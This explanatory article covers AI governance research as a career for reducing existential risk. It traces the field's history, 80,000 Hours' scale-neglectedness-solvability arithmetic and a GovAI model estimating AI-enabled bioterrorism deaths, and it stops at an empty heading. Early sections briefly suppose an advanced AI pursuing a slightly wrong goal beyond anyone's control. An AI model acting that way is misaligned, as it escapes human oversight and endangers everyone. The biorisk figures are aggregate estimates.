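# AI governance research as a career for reducing existential risk

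## What is AI governance research, and how did it become a career?

AI governance is the set of norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. The term also refers to the study of those things, which has become a small profession. Its members work at think tanks, universities, non-profits, government bodies and AI companies. They write analysis that they hope will inform the rules, and mostly don't hold office, lobby or build AI systems themselves. Since about 2017, career advisers have recommended this work to people who worry about existential risk.

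An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing most of its future potential. A global dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might count as an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody, while a world war that killed one person in ten would not if the survivors could rebuild.

Much of the interest in such risks comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find, by evidence and reasoning, the ways of doing the most good, and to act on them. Many of its members hold some version of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. If the future could contain vastly more people than are alive today, then an event that cuts it off destroys much more than the lives it takes at the time. (Nobody needs longtermism to oppose extinction, which would also kill everyone now living.)

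Writers from this background tend to define AI governance by what they hope it will achieve. The EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, defines it as the study of norms, policies and institutions that can help humanity through the transition to advanced AI. AI policy in the ordinary sense is much broader. In *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, Miles Brundage estimated that less than a tenth of it dealt specifically with highly capable future systems, while a larger and faster-growing body of work dealt with nearer-term issues such as driverless cars and drones.

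### Why AI might be an existential risk

The usual argument is that if AI systems came to outperform people at science, strategy, persuasion and hacking, they, or whoever controlled them, would hold a great deal of power. Engineers cannot yet write down everything that people value, so they give a system a goal that only approximates what they want. A system that pursued a slightly wrong goal with superhuman skill might act in ways that nobody predicted or could stop. Allan Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, listed this failure as one of four sources of catastrophe. He also feared that AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could make totalitarian rule very hard to dislodge, that sudden shifts in military power could set off a war between great powers, and that competition might gradually force everyone to trade away what they value in order to keep up.

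Dafoe said that writing about extreme risks did not mean he thought them probable. He cited a survey in which the median AI expert gave about a 10% chance that machines would beat humans at every task within a decade, and about a 25% chance within two decades, but he warned readers not to treat such forecasts as especially reliable.

Dafoe thought this problem needed more than engineering because companies and countries are racing to build AI. Making a system safe takes time and money, so a developer that fears losing its lead has a motive to skimp on safety. The harm would fall largely on people in other countries and later generations, who had no part in the decision. Economists call this a negative externality, which markets handle badly. The work is therefore divided between two neighbouring fields. AI safety deals with how to build the systems, and AI governance deals with the institutions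 and incentives around the people who build and use them. Dafoe even called the right institutions "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with the risks. That seems too strong, because good institutions could give engineers more time but can't guarantee that they will find a solution.

### Four kinds of job

Someone who wants to "work in AI governance" may mean any of four jobs, and good advice for one can be bad for another. Suppose a government is considering a law that puts extra duties on any company that trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power.

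Strategy researchers study big-picture questions, such as whether the worst dangers come from the largest general-purpose models and whether the world would be safer if a few actors or many controlled such systems. Brundage used the term "AI strategy" for questions like these, including which research problems deserve priority. Strategy researchers usually produce arguments, and there is often little data that could settle them.

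Policy research takes the goal more or less as given and looks for rules that would achieve it. In 2025, for example, staff at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research and training organisation that began at Oxford, forecast how many frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) will pass various computing thresholds through 2028. Such forecasts could help regulators decide where to set a threshold. GovAI staff also studied how to regulate firms that modify someone else's finished model (GovAI, *Annual Report 2025*, 2026).

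Technical AI governance develops ways to check what a company has done, which neither of these other kinds of work provides. For example, it studies how an outsider could verify the computing power behind a training run, or test whether a model would help somebody make a pathogen. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel and Bucknall, 2024) lists three uses for the field: identifying where intervention is needed, assessing whether a proposed measure would work, and designing mechanisms for enforcement, incentives or compliance.

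Policy practice is the part of AI governance work that isn't research, such as drafting bills, negotiating with colleagues who dislike them, writing a company's internal rules, and campaigning. Brundage thought it called for relatively stronger social skills. He also noted that one person can do both, and some do. Markus Anderljung of GovAI, for example, served as a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which details how companies could meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act.

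### From a book to a research group

In 2014 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines far better than humans at all important tasks and how hard they might be to control. Some chapters are more about power than engineering. In them, Bostrom asked how quickly such a machine might arrive, whether the first project to build one could dominate everyone else, and what would happen if several rivals built them at the same time. Dafoe later recommended those chapters to newcomers as an overview of the issues.

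Funding followed within a year. According to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk were to share a £1 million grant for technical and policy research. The Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit, awarded the grant with money from Musk and Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of work on AI risk, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. In its own announcement, the Future of Humanity Institute noted that this growth came after Bostrom's bestseller.

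Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, put the funding for a joint Oxford-Cambridge policy centre at $1.5 million, which is probably the same award in dollars. By December 2015, according to CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015), Bostrom and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh were leading that centre, and the Leverhulme money had paid for another new one on the future of AI. The applicants for the joint centre had promised from the start to develop policies for governments and industry leaders to enact, but it soon became clear that nobody had many to offer.

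GovAI developed inside Bostrom's institute. At the start of 2026, GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, dated its founding to ten years earlier, when the most impressive AI systems played Go and Atari games and were, in his words, "more or less toys". That date is approximate. In 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, a May 2018 interview, Dafoe described a group that had only recently come together, with almost a dozen people working on the problem. GovAI (2018) listed five full-time researchers, plus affiliates, and presented the name "Center for the Governance of AI" as a sign of the group's growth. In 2016, the group was presumably a few colleagues with a shared interest and no separate name.

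In 2017, 80,000 Hours made it possible for people outside a small group of colleagues in Oxford to read about AI governance research and aim for a career in it. The non-profit, which came out of effective altruism and publishes advice on high-impact careers, published Brundage's guide and then opened its new podcast with him. *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists* (Wiblin, 2017) introduced the field through its questions: who would decide when a smarter-than-human system was safe to deploy, how to stop organisations from deploying one early for fear of a competitor, and whether the world needs a treaty to prevent an arms race.

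Brundage encouraged people with research experience to do research. He thought there was little point in advocacy yet because there were so few good proposals to advocate. Even in a later revision of the guide, his "nearly comprehensive" list of places outside government doing serious long-term work had only eight entries, three of them AI companies or their laboratories.

### Flynn's bottleneck

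In September 2017 Carrick Flynn gave a fuller and more discouraging account of why there was so little to advocate. Flynn had spent more than a year as the main recruiter at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Brookings' *Carrick Flynn* describes him as GovAI's founding assistant director. In an essay for effective altruists who wanted to join the field, he told most of them they couldn't be of direct use yet.

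His argument centered on what he called disentanglement research. He coined the term, according to the EA Forum's *Disentanglement research* entry, for work in an area so young that its core concepts, questions and methods are still under-defined. Garfinkel gave Flynn an example. AI might improve piecemeal over decades, as industrial machinery did, or it might leap from roughly today's level to superhuman ability in a short time. Most serious thinkers had their own picture of what would happen, and they struggled even to explain it to one another. Until somebody sorted out the possible scenarios, nobody could say that a given policy would help in one and do harm in another.

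Flynn reasoned that disentangling the big questions would produce smaller ones that an economist or a lawyer could answer. The answers would add up to a strategic direction, which would lead to policy recommendations, and only then would there be work for the many people able to carry them out. In 2017 progress had stalled at the first step. Flynn thought it unclear whether governments should build a national AI laboratory or whether developers should face strict liability for accidents. He could name only three or four recommendations that held up whatever happened, such as funding safety research and avoiding an arms race. Guessing at the rest seemed dangerous to him, because it is hard to get a law reversed just after lobbying for it, and much easier to start an arms race than to stop one.

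It was hard to hire more people to do the disentangling. Flynn had tried it himself and, by his own account, failed. He had come to see it as a rare aptitude, only loosely related to other talents, and thought the only good sign that a candidate had it was that they had already done it. The institutions were also too small to absorb many newcomers. His own institute had four operations posts to fill within months, and research groups are hard to build without managers. He did want certain specialists, including people who knew Chinese politics, international relations or forecasting. He advised everyone else to build up skills and contacts, get into positions of influence, preferably in the US government, and be ready to act when the direction became clear.

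One reader with contacts in Washington replied that if the strategists waited until they felt ready, other people would write AI policy with less care and would already have the influence by then. This is a good objection, and it uses Flynn's own premise: if early choices are hard to undo, it matters a lot who makes them. But it doesn't show that anyone in 2017 knew which policies to push. Neither side had evidence on whether a cautious expert involved in policymaking does more good than a confident one does harm, and much depends on that. Flynn's evidence for the bottleneck was mostly his experience of hiring. GovAI's 2018 report supports part of it, since the group was receiving many applications and had to enlarge its hiring process. Flynn's essay now carries a notice that he no longer endorses it.

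### Dafoe's agenda

Dafoe, then GovAI's director, drafted a research agenda in July 2017 and released its first full version in August 2018. The agenda seems to be an attempt to clear the blockage by writing the questions down. He asked readers to imagine that, a year from now, a leading laboratory comes to believe a big push could give it superhuman abilities in strategic domains within 6 to 24 months. He then asked what the laboratory and governments should do, and what everyone would wish they had worked out beforehand. Dafoe sees AI governance as preparing for that moment and for other high-stakes effects of advanced AI.

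He divided the research into three clusters and explained them by analogy with building a city. Work on the technical landscape covers what AI can do, how fast it is improving and how much safety costs, and is like studying the price and strength of steel. Work on AI politics is like studying the developers, residents and businesses, who want different things and may hurt each other in pursuing them. Ideal governance is like the city's master plan, and covers the institutions people would build if they could cooperate. A draft that circulated in 2017 had a fourth cluster, on crafting policies, which the published agenda dropped.

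In the agenda, Dafoe also advised newcomers to prefer questions that were important, neglected and tractable. He considered a question more tractable if a researcher could tackle it in isolation or reduce it to a matter of fact, and Flynn had been asking for questions like these. But Dafoe declined to rank the agenda's questions. He called the document neither parsimonious nor comprehensive, compared it to a firehose, and warned that getting up to speed could take several months.

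GovAI's recent output looks much more like policy research than disentanglement. In 2025 its researchers compared the cost of building a data centre in the United Arab Emirates and the United States, and measured how much AI speeds up legal work. This kind of research seems to have become possible mostly because AI is now real enough to measure, though the early strategists' work may have helped. At the end of 2025 GovAI had 40 full-time staff, including visitors and operations people, and its research team had grown from 11 to 17 that year.

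Someone looking for such a job in 2026 has far more options than Brundage could list. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* lists think tanks such as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and RAND in the United States and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain. Its non-profits include GovAI, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the Institute for Law and AI, and Epoch AI, which tracks and forecasts AI progress. It also lists Coefficient Giving, which it notes is 80,000 Hours' main funder. Governments now hire researchers directly, at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, where several former GovAI fellows and scholars have gone. Other GovAI alumni have joined Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Microsoft. 80,000 Hours also lists research jobs at AI companies, but warns that people who take them may end up helping to make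 AI more capable.

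## Why do effective altruist career advisers rank it so highly?

80,000 Hours has ranked AI governance at or near the top of its recommended careers for most of the time since 2018. Its advisers start with problems and then consider jobs. In 2018 it told readers to pick two to four global problems, work out what was holding up progress on each, look for careers that would relieve those bottlenecks, and then favour the options that suited them best.

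### The good done by one more person

The advisers think that the choice of problem may matter more to a person's impact than anything else about their career, so they need some way to compare AI risk with, say, malaria. Coefficient Giving created the method they use, and 80,000 Hours developed it further with staff at the Future of Humanity Institute. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits the good that one more person can do into three factors:

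- scale = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- solvability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person

Multiply the three and the percentages cancel, which leaves the good done per extra person.

Scale is how much better the world would be if somebody solved the whole problem. The 80,000 Hours career guide chapter *How to choose which world problem to focus on* cites the physicist David MacKay's calculation that British people would save at most 0.01% of their energy if they never again left a phone charger plugged in. Even a completely successful campaign against idle chargers would therefore achieve almost nothing.

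Solvability is the share of a problem that would be solved by doubling the effort on it. Neglectedness depends on how much effort the problem already gets. One recruit enlarges a staff of ten by 10%, but a staff of 1,000 by 0.1%. The advisers expect early workers to take the best opportunities and leave harder ones for those who come later. They assume that returns are roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of effort produces about the same amount of progress. If two problems are equally large and one gets ten times the resources, an extra person working on that one does about a tenth as much good.

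80,000 Hours looks for problems that others neglect because they don't much care about the victims, not problems neglected for good reasons, for example because nobody can do anything about them. The argument is that if you care about something ten times more than the average person does, you should expect to find about ten times as much good to do there, judged by your own values. Future generations can't vote or buy anything, so a longtermist expects the world to spend far too little on protecting them. This reasoning leads from a general wish to do good to a cause as unusual as AI risk.

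### A worked example

Suppose that AI carries a 10% existential risk, that 1,000 people work full-time on reducing it, and that another 1,000 would remove 1% of it. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them.

Each of the new recruits then removes, on average, a thousandth of 1% of the risk, or one part in 100,000. Since the risk itself is 10%, the absolute chance of catastrophe falls by one in a million. About eight billion people are alive today. If the catastrophe would kill them all, one extra person saves about 8,000 lives in expectation, meaning on average across all the ways things might turn out. (In almost all of those ways the person makes no difference.)

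80,000 Hours gets the same answer with a points system in which two extra points mean ten times as much good. A 10% extinction risk scores 16 for scale, a workforce of 1,000 scores 6 for neglectedness, and removing 1% of the risk by doubling the effort scores 4 for solvability. The total is 26, midway between two of its benchmarks. It equates 24 points with a one-in-ten-million reduction in existential risk per person, and 28 with a reduction of one in 100,000.

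If returns are logarithmic, the first new recruit achieves about 1.4 times as much as the average of the thousand. The calculation also assumes that the recruit stays as long as everyone else, but someone who spends two years on AI while colleagues spend twenty contributes only a tenth as much. Counting lives also leaves out existential catastrophes that kill nobody.

Still, a donor would need about $24 million to save 8,000 lives through today's cheapest life-saving health programmes, which cost around $3,000 per life according to 80,000 Hours. A person who accepted the estimate's inputs would find few other careers that compete, even if they gave no weight to future generations.

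But the result depends heavily on its assumptions. If the field already had 10,000 people and doubling it still removed 1% of the risk, each recruit would do a tenth as much. Each recruit's expected impact would also fall to a tenth if the work had a 55% chance of helping and a 45% chance of doing equal harm.

| Assumptions | Fall in the chance of catastrophe per extra person | Expected lives saved among people now alive |
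|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 |
| Field ten times larger | 1 in 10 million | 800 |
| 55% chance of helping, 45% of doing equal harm | 1 in 10 million | 800 |
| Both changes | 1 in 100 million | 80 |

At $3,000 a life, saving 80 people costs $240,000, which a well-paid professional could give away over a career. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* describes people who do this, such as Jeff Kaufman, who became a software engineer at Google and donated an unusually large share of his income. So under assumptions that don't seem extreme, an ordinary donor could save as many living people as an AI governance researcher. A longtermist would reply that malaria nets don't protect the whole future, which probably settles the question for them. For everyone else, the comparison is close enough that the answer depends on the inputs.

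The possibility of harm is the more worrying change, because at odds of 45% to 55% the expected effect becomes negative, and the enormous scale of the problem then counts against joining. The career guide describes Scared Straight, a well-meant programme that showed young offenders what prison was like to frighten them into behaving. They probably committed more crimes as a result, and the Washington State Institute for Public Policy estimated that each dollar spent did more than $200 of social harm. Researchers found this out by comparing the participants with similar young people who had not taken part. AI policy researchers can't make a similar comparison, because they can't observe what would have happened without their work.

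### Fit, career capital and replacement

The formula describes an average recruit, and the advisers adjust it for personal fit, which is how well somebody would do in a job compared with others who might hold it. On the 80,000 Hours scale, a person who could become a world leader in the field gets four more points than one who has no relevant skills or couldn't stay motivated, and four points means a hundredfold difference. The advisers also claim that top performers within a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median. Fit matters much more for a researcher than for somebody earning to give, because a charity can use a donation equally well however good the donor is at their job.

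The advisers also value career capital, which is anything that helps a person do more good later, such as skills, credentials, contacts and savings. A junior researcher whose first three reports change nothing may still have chosen well if the experience leads to a job where their decisions matter.

The estimate also depends on counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the person. The formula gives the value of an *extra* person, but somebody who wins an existing post may only be replacing the runner-up. 80,000 Hours' *Our top tips for becoming a better applicant* describes a hiring manager with 500 applications to read. If the runner-up would have done the job 90% as well, the winner adds only a tenth of what the job achieves, unless the runner-up then finds other useful work in the field. That could cut the 8,000 lives to 800 again.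 This reduction doesn't apply to somebody who creates a new post or takes one that would otherwise stay empty.

### Dafoe's case for research

None of this explains why a person worried about AI should do research rather than lobby, join a ministry or run a course for newcomers. Dafoe gave the fullest argument for research in *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (2020). He thought that most of the value of doing research came from benefits other than the research produced.

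In his model, researchers first build up what he calls assets, such as written reports, advisers whom decision-makers trust, or a shared understanding among rivals of the danger they all face. Later, when somebody, perhaps a chief executive, a general or a diplomat, has to make an important decision about AI, these assets help them make it well.

Dafoe contrasts two ways of valuing research. In the "product model", a funder pays for a written answer to a specific question, much as governments funded COVID-19 vaccine research to get a vaccine. In the "field building model", which he prefers, the funder also pays for researchers to become more competent, gain authority, bring in specialists from other disciplines, and train, test and place junior colleagues. Dafoe guessed that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research came from these other benefits. He thought the written product mattered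 more in technical AI safety, but still accounted for less than half of the value.

Dafoe's main example is the international control of AI. He predicted that any plan written many years in advance would almost certainly fail, because too much would depend on which governments were strong, how dangerous AI had turned out to be and who was in charge at the time. He cited nuclear weapons as a precedent. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped others see the need for global control, but the actual attempt in 1945 and 1946 depended on espionage, bargaining over Eastern Europe and the personalities of a few officials. In Dafoe's view, a society can usefully prepare by developing a group of people who have thought hard about the problem, can adapt to circumstances and have access to those in power.

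Dafoe also wanted those people to have varied expertise, because he thought catastrophe could come from a whole ecology of AI systems, or from AI acting as a general-purpose technology like electricity, as well as from the single superintelligent machine escaping control that many longtermists imagine. If that machine were the main danger, it would make sense to concentrate on the few groups likely to build it. But nobody planned for the combustion engine to produce suburban sprawl, blitzkrieg and climate change, and no single person could have prevented them. Similarly, better sensors and faster analysis of satellite images might make a country fear losing its nuclear weapons in a surprise attack, making nuclear war more likely even if no AI system escaped control. An expert on submarines or competition law might therefore matter as much as an expert on machine learning.

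The 80% is a guess by Dafoe, who had a stake in the answer because he had built a research group that did this kind of training. It also makes the theory hard to test, because a report that no official ever reads can still count as a success if its author learned something by writing it. And if most of the value lies in skills, contacts and authority, a post in government might supply them more directly. Dafoe replies that people get these things by trying to do good research. He compares this to public grants for basic science, which governments award on scientific merit but justify by the trained people and networks that the research produces.

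Dafoe expected written research to matter more as particular problems became urgent and someone had to draft rules. Governments now have AI laws to write and enforce, so by his reasoning the figure is probably below 80% today.

80,000 Hours supports its case for the research path with the example of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which fits Dafoe's model well. CSET's researchers started on AI export controls and related questions in 2019, when few policymakers were interested. Once the government wanted expertise, they testified to Congress, and CSET's founding director became a technology and national security adviser to the president. But 80,000 Hours chose this example knowing that CSET had succeeded. According to the same review, several experts warn that much AI governance research may prove useless. Even when a government adopts a policy, it is usually hard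 to know whether a given report made the difference or whether the policy was good.

### How much rests on guesses

The 10% in the worked example matches a well-known estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord. As Dafoe notes, Ord gave a 1 in 10 chance that unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from what people want, causes an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. Ord put engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 and nuclear war at 1 in 1,000. These are one careful person's judgements, and there are no past human extinctions to check them against. If the true figure for AI is 1%, the 8,000 lives in the example become 800.

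The case for working on AI risk can still hold if the probability of catastrophe is lower. Rohin Shah, who leads work on safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that he knows of no particularly compelling argument that AI will end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default. He works on the problem anyway because he finds the possibility plausible enough to justify a lot of effort. This seems right, since few people would board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing. The argument requires only a risk worth reducing and some way to reduce it.

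The weaker input is solvability. When 80,000 Hours redefined the term as the share of a problem that doubling resources would solve, it suggested 10% to 100% where progress is easy and 1% where it is slow. The 1% in the example therefore reflects an assumption that progress is slow, and no study of AI governance supports it. The true figure could be 0.01%. The career guide quotes David Anderson of the Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy, who says that perhaps three-quarters or more of rigorously evaluated social programmes turn out to have small, zero or negative effects. The outcomes of AI governance research are harder to measure than the outcomes of those programmes.

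*Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours and the wider movement give neglectedness too much weight with very little justification, though it looks like the most solid factor because you can count the people working on a problem. The advisers accept that returns can increase when fewer than about 100 people work on an issue, and AI governance was that small in 2017. Flynn complained at the time that the field had too few managers and too little direction to use newcomers. If he was right, the formula counted the field's small size as a reason to join when it was partly a reason to stay away.

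A problem's score also depends on how it is defined, and 80,000 Hours admits that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones. The 1,000 workers in the example might include engineers who work on AI safety, or only people who work on governance. If only governance staff count, the 10% has to be reduced to the part of the risk that governance could remove. Using the smaller workforce with the full 10% would make the career look better than it is.

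The advisers say to take the scores with "a lot of salt". The framework sometimes implies that one problem is 10,000 times more pressing than another, which the advisers don't believe. They feel reasonably confident in a ranking only when two problems differ by at least four points, and they treat a gap of three or less as a close call. Each tenfold change in the table above changes a score by two points, so two tenfold errors would be enough to erase a four-point gap.

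### The ranking from 2018 to 2025

80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016. In 2018 it published ten "priority paths", with AI policy and strategy first, ahead of technical safety research and grantmaking. The advisers called all ten extremely competitive, and AI governance research was out of reach for almost all readers. A profile of the path from around the end of 2021 said that until recently it had been very hard to enter as a researcher without quickly becoming one of the top 30 or so people in the field, though it suggested that policy posts could absorb hundreds.

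Technical safety research later moved ahead, but 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* put AI governance and policy back in first place in August 2024. It gave nine reasons, including that there were many more jobs, that governments seemed readier to act, and that technical experts could now help design tests for dangerous capabilities or rules for the supply of computing power. The advisers knew of many people with technical track records who were moving into governance because they thought they could do more there. Jobs inside AI companies looked more influential than before. The companies had also begun to push back against regulation, so more people were needed to defend sensible rules. The field was also still less developed than technical research.

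The remaining reasons were about how governance could reduce the risk. Even if engineers found a way to keep AI under control, somebody would still have to make sure every company used it. Better decisions about the pace of development could give the engineers more time. Governance might also help with dangers that a technical fix would not remove, such as terrorists using AI to make a pathogen or a government using it to make its rule permanent. The advisers thought it plausible, though highly uncertain, that such dangers made up most of the risk.

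These are good reasons to work on AI policy, but most of them aren't reasons to do research. Industry opposition is a reason to become an advocate, and new government jobs are a reason to become an official. 80,000 Hours made the same point in its update, saying that work on AI governance had largely meant researching new ideas when it first recommended the path, but no longer did by 2024. Some of the reasons also conflict, because a field with many new jobs is less neglected than it was.

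First place also meant less than it sounds. As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours explained that its ranking compared the paths for someone equally suited to all of them, and hardly anyone is. The best openings in a lower-ranked path would often be better than most of those in a higher-ranked one, and the advisers recommended that readers with several good options narrow them down mainly by fit. A gifted biologist should probably stay in biology, even though the list ranked AI governance first and biosecurity third.

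In 2025, 80,000 Hours also decided to focus its proactive effort on helping people deal with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. Its advisers thought AGI by 2030 was plausible and that people had a chance to influence it before laws and norms were settled. They kept their older advice online but planned little or no new research on careers outside AI. They acknowledged that they were "taking a bet" and that other causes would get less attention.

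One commenter wanted the AI project to have its own name, so that 80,000 Hours could keep helping people who cared about other things. The commenter added that if transformative AI really was five years away, the world also needed its experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics at their best right now. The staff agreed that this work was valuable and said they would still cover it where it affected how AI turned out. But they had limited time and thought their next efforts would do the most good on AI.

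The bet may be good, but it makes the ranking less informative. An organisation that has mostly stopped investigating other causes can judge which AI careers look best, but it is less likely to discover that AI no longer deserves first place.

### The "key bottleneck" label

By mid-2026, 80,000 Hours had dropped its numbered ranking. Its *Top career paths* lists more than 20 careers and marks six of them "Key bottleneck": AI safety fieldbuilding, grantmaking, pandemic prevention, US electoral politics, scaling organisations and technical governance. It splits the former AI governance and policy path into several, including separate entries for research, advocacy and work in the US government. Neither AI policy and strategy research nor technical safety research has that label.

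The list doesn't define the label, but the 2018 method suggests a meaning. In that method, a bottleneck was whatever held up progress on a problem, and the best careers were the ones that relieved it. The review of fieldbuilding, which means bringing people, money and organisations into a field, supports this reading. It says that some of the most promising fieldbuilding roles are hard to fill because many qualified people prefer to work on AI risk directly. *Building the field of AI safety* gives the example of university groups, which can greatly increase the number of students entering the field but easily fall apart without strong organisers.

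Technical governance needs a rarer mix of skills, and people who have it presumably get many other job offers. According to 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance*, the main requirement is a quantitative background, especially in computer science or machine learning, but being able to explain technical ideas to non-experts often matters more than being at the frontier of research.

The label more likely means that money or jobs are available and too few people take them up than simply that few people do the work. Macrostrategy research, which asks what the biggest threats are and what a good future would look like, probably has only dozens of dedicated researchers worldwide, but it doesn't have the label. It also has very few jobs. In 2026, Luke Muehlhauser, who leads grantmaking on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, told 80,000 Hours that he wanted new organisations to investigate AI incidents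 and check companies' safety claims. He thought many of them could attract substantial funding, but that too few people were willing to build them.

If this reading is correct, the missing label reflects the supply of researchers and doesn't imply that the research has stopped being useful. In November 2026 Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours argued that Congress would probably slow the AI race only after another shocking incident, and that its response would depend on which ideas were already available, so he wanted people to think the proposals through beforehand. Dafoe's theory helps explain how the research can still be useful without the label. If most of the value of research comes from the people it trains and connects, then those who recruit, fund and manage researchers may be producing that value more directly, and fewer people want to do their jobs.

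Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is less attached to lists of careers than 80,000 Hours is. *Career choice* explains that he distinguishes between choosing a path to a particular role, choosing a cause, following rules of thumb such as "do work you can be great at", and building an aptitude that is useful in many roles and causes. 80,000 Hours mostly takes the first approach, while Karnofsky has concentrated on the last, though he advises people to try more than one approach. On his approach, someone with a talent for making sense of messy questions would get very good at that and then look for where it was needed. That might well be AI governance, but its exact rank on a list of careers wouldn't matter much.

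## What do AI governance researchers do, and what skills does it take?

AI companies test whether their models could help somebody make a biological weapon. A high score on a virology test is worrying, but a company or government can't tell from it how much more likely an attack has become. Luca Righetti, a senior research fellow at GovAI, tried to estimate that increase in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (December 2025). His report is a good first example of governance research because he explains nearly every step.

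### From a test result to an expected death toll

Righetti first had to choose a question narrow enough to answer. He considered only individuals or very small groups who make a virus to start an epidemic, and left out state weapons programmes and anthrax. Biological attacks between 1970 and 2019, mostly with agents such as anthrax, salmonella and ricin, killed nine people, whereas an epidemic can kill millions. He was most interested in attackers without expert training. Trained biologists and well-funded groups may already be able to make a dangerous virus, so AI would probably make less difference to them.

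He then imagined two test results from a future AI system. In the first, a randomised trial finds that AI help raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months. In the second, graduates with AI help write attack plans that a panel of national security judges scores at 7 out of 9. Teams with only the internet had scored 3.5 on the same scale in a 2023 study by Mouton and colleagues. Righetti wanted to know how the risk would change if a system produced both results and nobody added safeguards.

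His estimate multiplies six numbers:

expected deaths per year = people with the education and money to attempt it × share who could make the virus in a laboratory × share of those who could also overcome the obstacles outside it × share who would try in a given year × chance that an attack becomes an epidemic × deaths if it does

Righetti needed rough estimation and some patience with official statistics to get the first number. About 2,600 people a year earn a relevant biology PhD in the United States. He multiplied this by 16 years, assumed that 60% could afford the equipment, and multiplied by 3.5 to cover the rest of the world. That gives about 87,000 people, which he rounded to 100,000 and then raised to 150,000 after looking at private estimates. He used the same method to estimate the number of science and engineering graduates at 20 million.

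The second number was harder to estimate because the experts disagreed. Some of the people Righetti interviewed thought that even a biology PhD would struggle with a virus outside their specialism, while others thought most beginners could succeed. He also used a survey of 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), whose answers ranged over several orders of magnitude. The median answers implied that about 11% of biology PhDs and 1% of other science graduates would succeed, and Righetti settled on 20% and 1%. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey in more detail.

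The answer also depends on how long an attacker would keep trying. Righetti looked at how long terrorists spent preparing bomb plots and, as a check, at how long ordinary people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. He concluded that of the attackers who put in a month of work, only about 16% would last six months. An AI system that helped people only after a year of practice would therefore add little to the risk. Researchers need imagination to find comparisons like gym memberships, but they also need to be careful not to rely on them too much.

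Estimating the third number required understanding conditional probability. Somebody who has already made a virus is probably more capable and patient than the average person, so they are more likely to manage the rest of an attack. Several reviewers of an early draft pointed this out, and Righetti raised his figures. His final estimate was a success rate of about two-thirds for biology PhDs and between a quarter and a third for everybody else.

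There is much less evidence on how many capable people would want to start an epidemic. Righetti guessed that about 0.3 in a million biology PhDs would try in a given year, and the other graduates at a tenth of that rate. He gave an attack a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, which he defined as an outbreak that kills at least 10,000 people. He published less of his reasoning for this figure because the details are sensitive, and researchers on subjects like this have to judge what to leave out. He estimated from the history of natural epidemics that an epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people on average.

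These are his central estimates for the numbers that AI would change most:

| | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means to attempt it | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus today | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could make it with AI help | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would try each year today, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
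| Would try each year with AI help, per million | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

With AI help, the number of people able to carry out such an attack rises from 89,000 to 981,000, and the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1.0%. The number of capable people grows elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people aren't biologists and Righetti thinks they are less likely to try. By the table's figures, biology PhDs account for around three-quarters of the risk today, while science and engineering graduates account for about 60% in the AI scenario.

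Righetti used a Monte Carlo simulation to turn the probabilities into expected deaths. A computer picks a value for each of the six numbers from its plausible range, multiplies them, and repeats this 100,000 times. The middle result was 2,000 expected deaths a year today and 14,000 in the AI scenario. Righetti valued each of the 12,000 extra deaths at about $8.75 million, based on a US government figure, for a total of roughly $100 billion in extra harm a year.

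Multiplying 1.05% by 2.5 million deaths gives about 26,000, not Righetti's headline figure of 14,000. This is probably because 2.5 million is an average, which a few enormous epidemics raise, while 14,000 is the simulation's median. If so, the average number of deaths is higher than his headline figure. His 90% range for the AI scenario runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year, so the choice between average and median is far from the largest source of uncertainty.

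Righetti assumed that the share of non-biologists who would try an attack would double, because people might find one more tempting if they knew AI had made it easier. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it. Without the doubling, the table's figures give an annual risk of roughly 0.6% instead of 1.0%.

### How experts and forecasters reviewed it

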